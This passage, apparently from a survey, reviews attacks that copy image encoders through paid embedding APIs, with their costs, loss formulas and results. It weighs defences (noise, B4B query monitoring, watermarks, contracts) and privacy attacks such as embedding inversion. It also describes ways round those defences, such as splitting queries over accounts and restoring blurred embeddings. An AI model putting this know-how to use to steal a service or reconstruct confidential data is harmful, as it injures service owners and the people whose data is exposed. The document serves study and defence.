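StolenEncoder copied CLIP's ResNet-50 image encoder using 113,000 photographs from STL10, a public dataset. Training the copy took 53.9 hours on one graphics card, whereas OpenAI used about 256,000 card-hours to train the original. The queries would cost about $14 at Google's current price for embedding an image. Copying Clarifai's encoder took 5,000 queries and cost $16.

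The team then trained classifiers on the embeddings from each encoder. The last column is for an encoder that Google trained on ImageNet and released publicly.

| Task | CLIP | Copy of CLIP | Clarifai | Copy of Clarifai | Google's public encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.7% | 96.6% | 97.4% | 97.0% | 98.2% |
| Clothing | 90.4% | 84.8% | 89.6% | 88.2% | 91.5% |
| House numbers | 70.9% | 71.3% | 67.2% | 68.4% | 72.7% |
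| Traffic signs | 80.5% | 74.5% | 61.0% | 58.2% | 75.3% |

The paper's main result is that each copy kept at least 93% of the original's accuracy. But Google's free encoder beat both copies on all four tasks, so downloading it would have been a better choice for these tasks. The classifiers also learned from tens of thousands of labelled images per task, which can make up for a mediocre encoder. The team copied only the image encoder and didn't test zero-shot classification, the ability that sets CLIP apart. A copier could try zero-shot classification by buying one text embedding per class from the service, since a good copy would place its image embeddings in the same space as the service's text embeddings.

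Liu, Jia and colleagues compare the $16 cost of copying with the $931.60 they paid Clarifai to train and test their classifiers without a copied model. The larger bill covers all 291,128 images in the four datasets. A few-shot customer with 160 training images would have paid about 50 cents, so copying saves money only for someone with a great many images to classify.

### Better copies from the same embeddings

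StolenEncoder matches each embedding separately. Cont-Steal, which Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can't Steal?*, introduced, also uses the relations between pictures. Let uᵢ be the copy's embedding of one altered version of picture i, and vᵢ the service's embedding of another. The loss for that picture is

−log [ exp(cos(uᵢ, vᵢ)/τ) / ( Σₖ exp(cos(uᵢ, vₖ)/τ) + Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(cos(uᵢ, uₖ)/τ) ) ]

This is close to how OpenAI trained CLIP, with the service's embeddings in place of the text embeddings. Lowering the loss moves uᵢ towards vᵢ and away from the embeddings of the other pictures in the batch.

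Sha's team used Cont-Steal to copy CLIP's image encoder, then measured how often classifiers built on the copy and on the original gave the same answer in a ten-class test. With STL10 photographs as queries, the classifiers agreed on 90.5% of the test pictures, compared with 55.0% when the copy was made by simple matching. Cont-Steal's agreement was 59.8% with pictures of clothing as queries, so the choice of query pictures still matters.

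Sha and colleagues' cost estimate for Cont-Steal looks too low. They allow $10 for queries at $1 per thousand, which covers sending 10,000 pictures once. But Cont-Steal sends a newly altered version of every picture in every pass, so 100 passes would cost $1,000, while the paper estimates that training the same small encoder from scratch costs about $60.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Refine, Discriminate and Align*, fixed this by querying the model with ten altered versions of each picture before training and using their average embedding as the target throughout. Copying CLIP took 600,000 queries for 60,000 pictures, which would cost about $72 at Google's price. Training took 16.2 hours on one GPU.

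The best evidence about commercial products comes from text. In *Can't Hide Behind the API*, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) trained their own models on embeddings bought from commercial services and matched the services' search quality for under $300. Many customers buy text embeddings for search, so this is a more realistic test than recognising digits.

### Which outputs give away most

Sha's team also compared copying from embeddings with copying from a classifier's answers. The original model was a small ten-class photograph classifier. A copy made using the original's training pictures agreed with it 78.5% of the time when trained on embeddings and 71.2% when trained only on labels. With only pictures of house numbers, agreement was 50.7% for embeddings and 19.2% for labels. Results from probabilities fall between those from labels and embeddings. With STL10 photographs as queries, a copy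 made from probabilities was 35.9% accurate, while one made from embeddings was 50.0% accurate, or 82.8% with Cont-Steal.

The comparison probably overstates the advantage of embeddings, because the copier who gets them also trains a final layer on correctly labelled examples. The order is still plausible, since an embedding holds hundreds of numbers and a ten-class prediction only ten. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) notes that copying can still work from labels alone, with more queries.

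The outputs rank in the same order for honest users, with embeddings most useful, then probabilities, then labels. With 16 images per class, LFA, which uses embeddings, beats AReS, which uses probabilities, by less than two points on EuroSAT but by more than 24 on DTD. With labels alone, AReS does worse than a local model trained without the service. An owner who withholds embeddings to prevent copying can therefore make the service much less useful to customers.

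Returning probabilities may also protect the model less than it seems to if customers can enter their own class names, because the probabilities reveal the differences between an image's similarities to those names. Someone copying the model who sends 1,000 varied names with each image gets up to 999 of these differences, which could describe the image almost as fully as its embedding. Rounding the probabilities would limit this, because most of them would be close to zero.

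### Blurring the embeddings

An owner can damage the embeddings slightly before returning them, hoping that a classifier built on them will still work but a copy trained on them won't. Liu, Jia and colleagues tested three versions of this defense on a small encoder of their own, again with traffic signs as the task.

| What the service returns | Customer's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
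| The full embedding | 75.0% | 74.6% |
| Every number rounded to one decimal | 66.3% | 75.1% |
| Only the 10 largest of 512 numbers | 48.7% | 63.4% |
| Noise designed to spoil a copy | 49.6% | 42.7% |

Rounding and cutting hurt the customer more than the copier. Plain random noise did the same in Sha's tests, where the strongest noise lowered the customer's accuracy from 73.4% to 9.8% and the copy's from 72.9% to 41.0%. This is probably because the customer's classifier gets a damaged embedding for every new image. The copier's network averages out much of the damage over thousands of pictures, and once trained it produces undamaged embeddings of its own. Only the specially designed noise hurt the copy more, and it still lowered the customer's accuracy by 25 points. For that test, the team also assumed the owner knew the copier's training settings.

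A copier can also undo some of the damage a defence does to the embeddings. In *BESA*, Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained one network to recognise which defence a service uses and another to restore the original embedding, which raised the accuracy of copies by up to 24.6 points. They tested the method on small encoders, but not on CLIP.

### Limiting and watching queries

A simple cap on queries would stop honest users rather than copiers, since copying Clarifai took 5,000 queries while the honest work in the same paper took 291,128. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), which deals with language models, argues that an owner has to watch a customer's traffic over time because single queries look harmless. But *Caliber* (2026) points out that, for services that return scores, heavy honest use can resemble copying in both volume and content. A copier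 can also spread the queries over several accounts.

B4B, from Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023), in *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*, looks at how varied the queries are. A customer with one task sends similar pictures, whose embeddings occupy a small part of the space, while a copier wants to cover all of it. B4B divides the space into 4,096 regions, or buckets, and tracks the fraction E that each customer's embeddings have reached. It then adds random noise of size

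σ = λ (exp(ln(α/λ) × E/β) − 1)

with λ = 0.000001, α = 1 and β = 0.8. At 30% coverage, σ is about 0.0002, which is harmless. It rises to 0.03 at 60% and to 1 at 80%. In the team's tests, noise of about 0.5 was enough to reduce a classifier to guessing.

B4B reduced honest customers' accuracy by less than one percentage point. It cut the accuracy of a copy made with 100,000 ImageNet pictures from 68.1% to 12.0% on a ten-class test. B4B also transforms each account's embeddings differently, for example by shuffling the numbers, to stop copiers from combining accounts. A copier with two accounts of 50,000 queries each reached 39.6% accuracy.

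These are the best results of any defence here, but B4B can penalise honest customers and miss copiers. The noise depends only on coverage, so an honest customer who needs embeddings for 50,000 ImageNet pictures gets the same noise as a copier who sends them. Anyone building a search engine for general photographs would have the same problem. For the copier, that noise cut accuracy from 65.2% to 35.7%. B4B would probably have failed to stop Liu and Jia's team, who copied Clarifai with 5,000 pictures from STL10, because Dubiński's team count STL10 as an honest customer's task.

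The B4B experiments used encoders with no paired text encoder. In a CLIP-style service, B4B would have to apply each account's transformation to text embeddings as well, and the transformation would have to preserve cosine similarities. Shuffling the image and text embeddings in the same way preserves them, but some of B4B's other transformations don't.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden behaviour, such as a fixed response to pictures with a certain pattern, that the owner hopes will carry over to any copy and prove where the copy came from. It doesn't prevent copying, and it has little effect on honest customers. In Sha's test, accuracy with a watermarked encoder was within about a point of accuracy with a clean one.

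The watermark mostly failed to carry over to the copy. On the main task, the watermarked encoder responded to the pattern 99.8% of the time, the Cont-Steal copy 13.0% and an unrelated clean encoder 9.5%. The copy's rate was so close to the clean encoder's that an owner could hardly use it to prove theft. *Robust and Minimally Invasive Watermarking for EaaS* (2024) reports that copiers can also remove earlier watermarks for text-embedding services.

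Watermarking CLIP poses an extra problem because changing its weights can disturb the match between images and text, according to *AGATE* (2025). VLPMarker, described in the survey *Watermarking Techniques for Large Language Models* (2024), avoids this by adding its trigger without changing the model's weights.

### Training on a service's answers

Owners can also forbid copying by contract. According to *Securing AI Systems* (2025), many AI providers' terms of service explicitly prohibit knowledge distillation (training one model to imitate another's outputs). Such a ban would affect the adaptation methods very differently.

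AReS is the most exposed because its priming stage is plain distillation, even if the result covers only one narrow task. BETA is a less obvious case, but its loss also pulls a local model towards the service's predictions.

LFA and other classifiers that take embeddings as inputs are safer in this respect, because their training targets are the user's own labels or the text embeddings of the class names, and nothing learns to imitate the encoder. BlackVIP and the template searches use the model's outputs only to improve the inputs they send it.

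Some contracts may forbid only products that compete with the provider's own, while others may forbid any training on outputs, so a customer who plans to use AReS should read the contract first. The provider would struggle to detect a breach, because 160 ordinary queries would not stand out from normal use.

### What the customer gives away

The owner of a service sees the images a customer sends. In the BAR trial, Tsai's team sent brain scans to Clarifai, and the learned border around each scan did not hide it. A hospital that did the same would be giving its patients' scans to an outside company. AReS sends only the training images, while LFA and BlackVIP also send every new image. With open weights, users can keep all their images on their own computers, which may matter more than a few points of accuracy for medical or personal photographs.

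Customers who store embeddings of confidential documents should also guard them as carefully as the documents themselves, because an attacker may be able to reconstruct the text. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes a method for doing this called Vec2Text. It starts with a guess at the text, has the encoder embed the guess, and uses the difference between that embedding and the stored one to improve the guess. It has worked on one of OpenAI's commercial text encoders.

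Even a learned visual prompt reveals something about the images it was trained on. In *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Prompts in Visual Prompt Learning*, Wu, Wen and colleagues (2023) studied what an outsider can learn from a 30-pixel frame that someone has sold or shared. One of their attacks infers facts about the training set as a whole, and the other infers whether a particular image was in it. Neither attack recovers the training images.

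For the first attack, the team trained 2,000 frames of their own on sets of faces that were either 30% or 70% male, then trained an image classifier to distinguish the two kinds of frame. On frames it hadn't seen, the classifier was right 93% to almost 100% of the time for one collection of faces and about 80% of the time for another. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier also always distinguished frames trained on 500 images from those trained on 2,000. Training it on only 400 frames made little difference.

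The second attack relies on overfitting. A model with the frame in place tends to be more confident about images the frame was trained on, so the attacker guesses that any image above a confidence threshold was in the training set. These guesses were right up to 93% of the time, again against 50% for random guessing. The attack is less accurate when the frame learns from more images. On one dataset, going from 2,000 training images to 5,000 lowered its accuracy from 86.6% to 64.0%. Few-shot prompts may therefore be especially vulnerable, since a 16-shot EuroSAT frame learns from only 160 images, but the team tried no set smaller than 500 and didn't test CLIP.

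Adding moderate noise to the frame before sharing it made the second attack little better than guessing, with a tolerable loss of accuracy. The noise did little against the first attack. An attacker who added the same noise to the practice frames could still infer the size of the training set, even when the noise was strong enough to make the frame useless. Someone whose training set is secret should keep the frame private.
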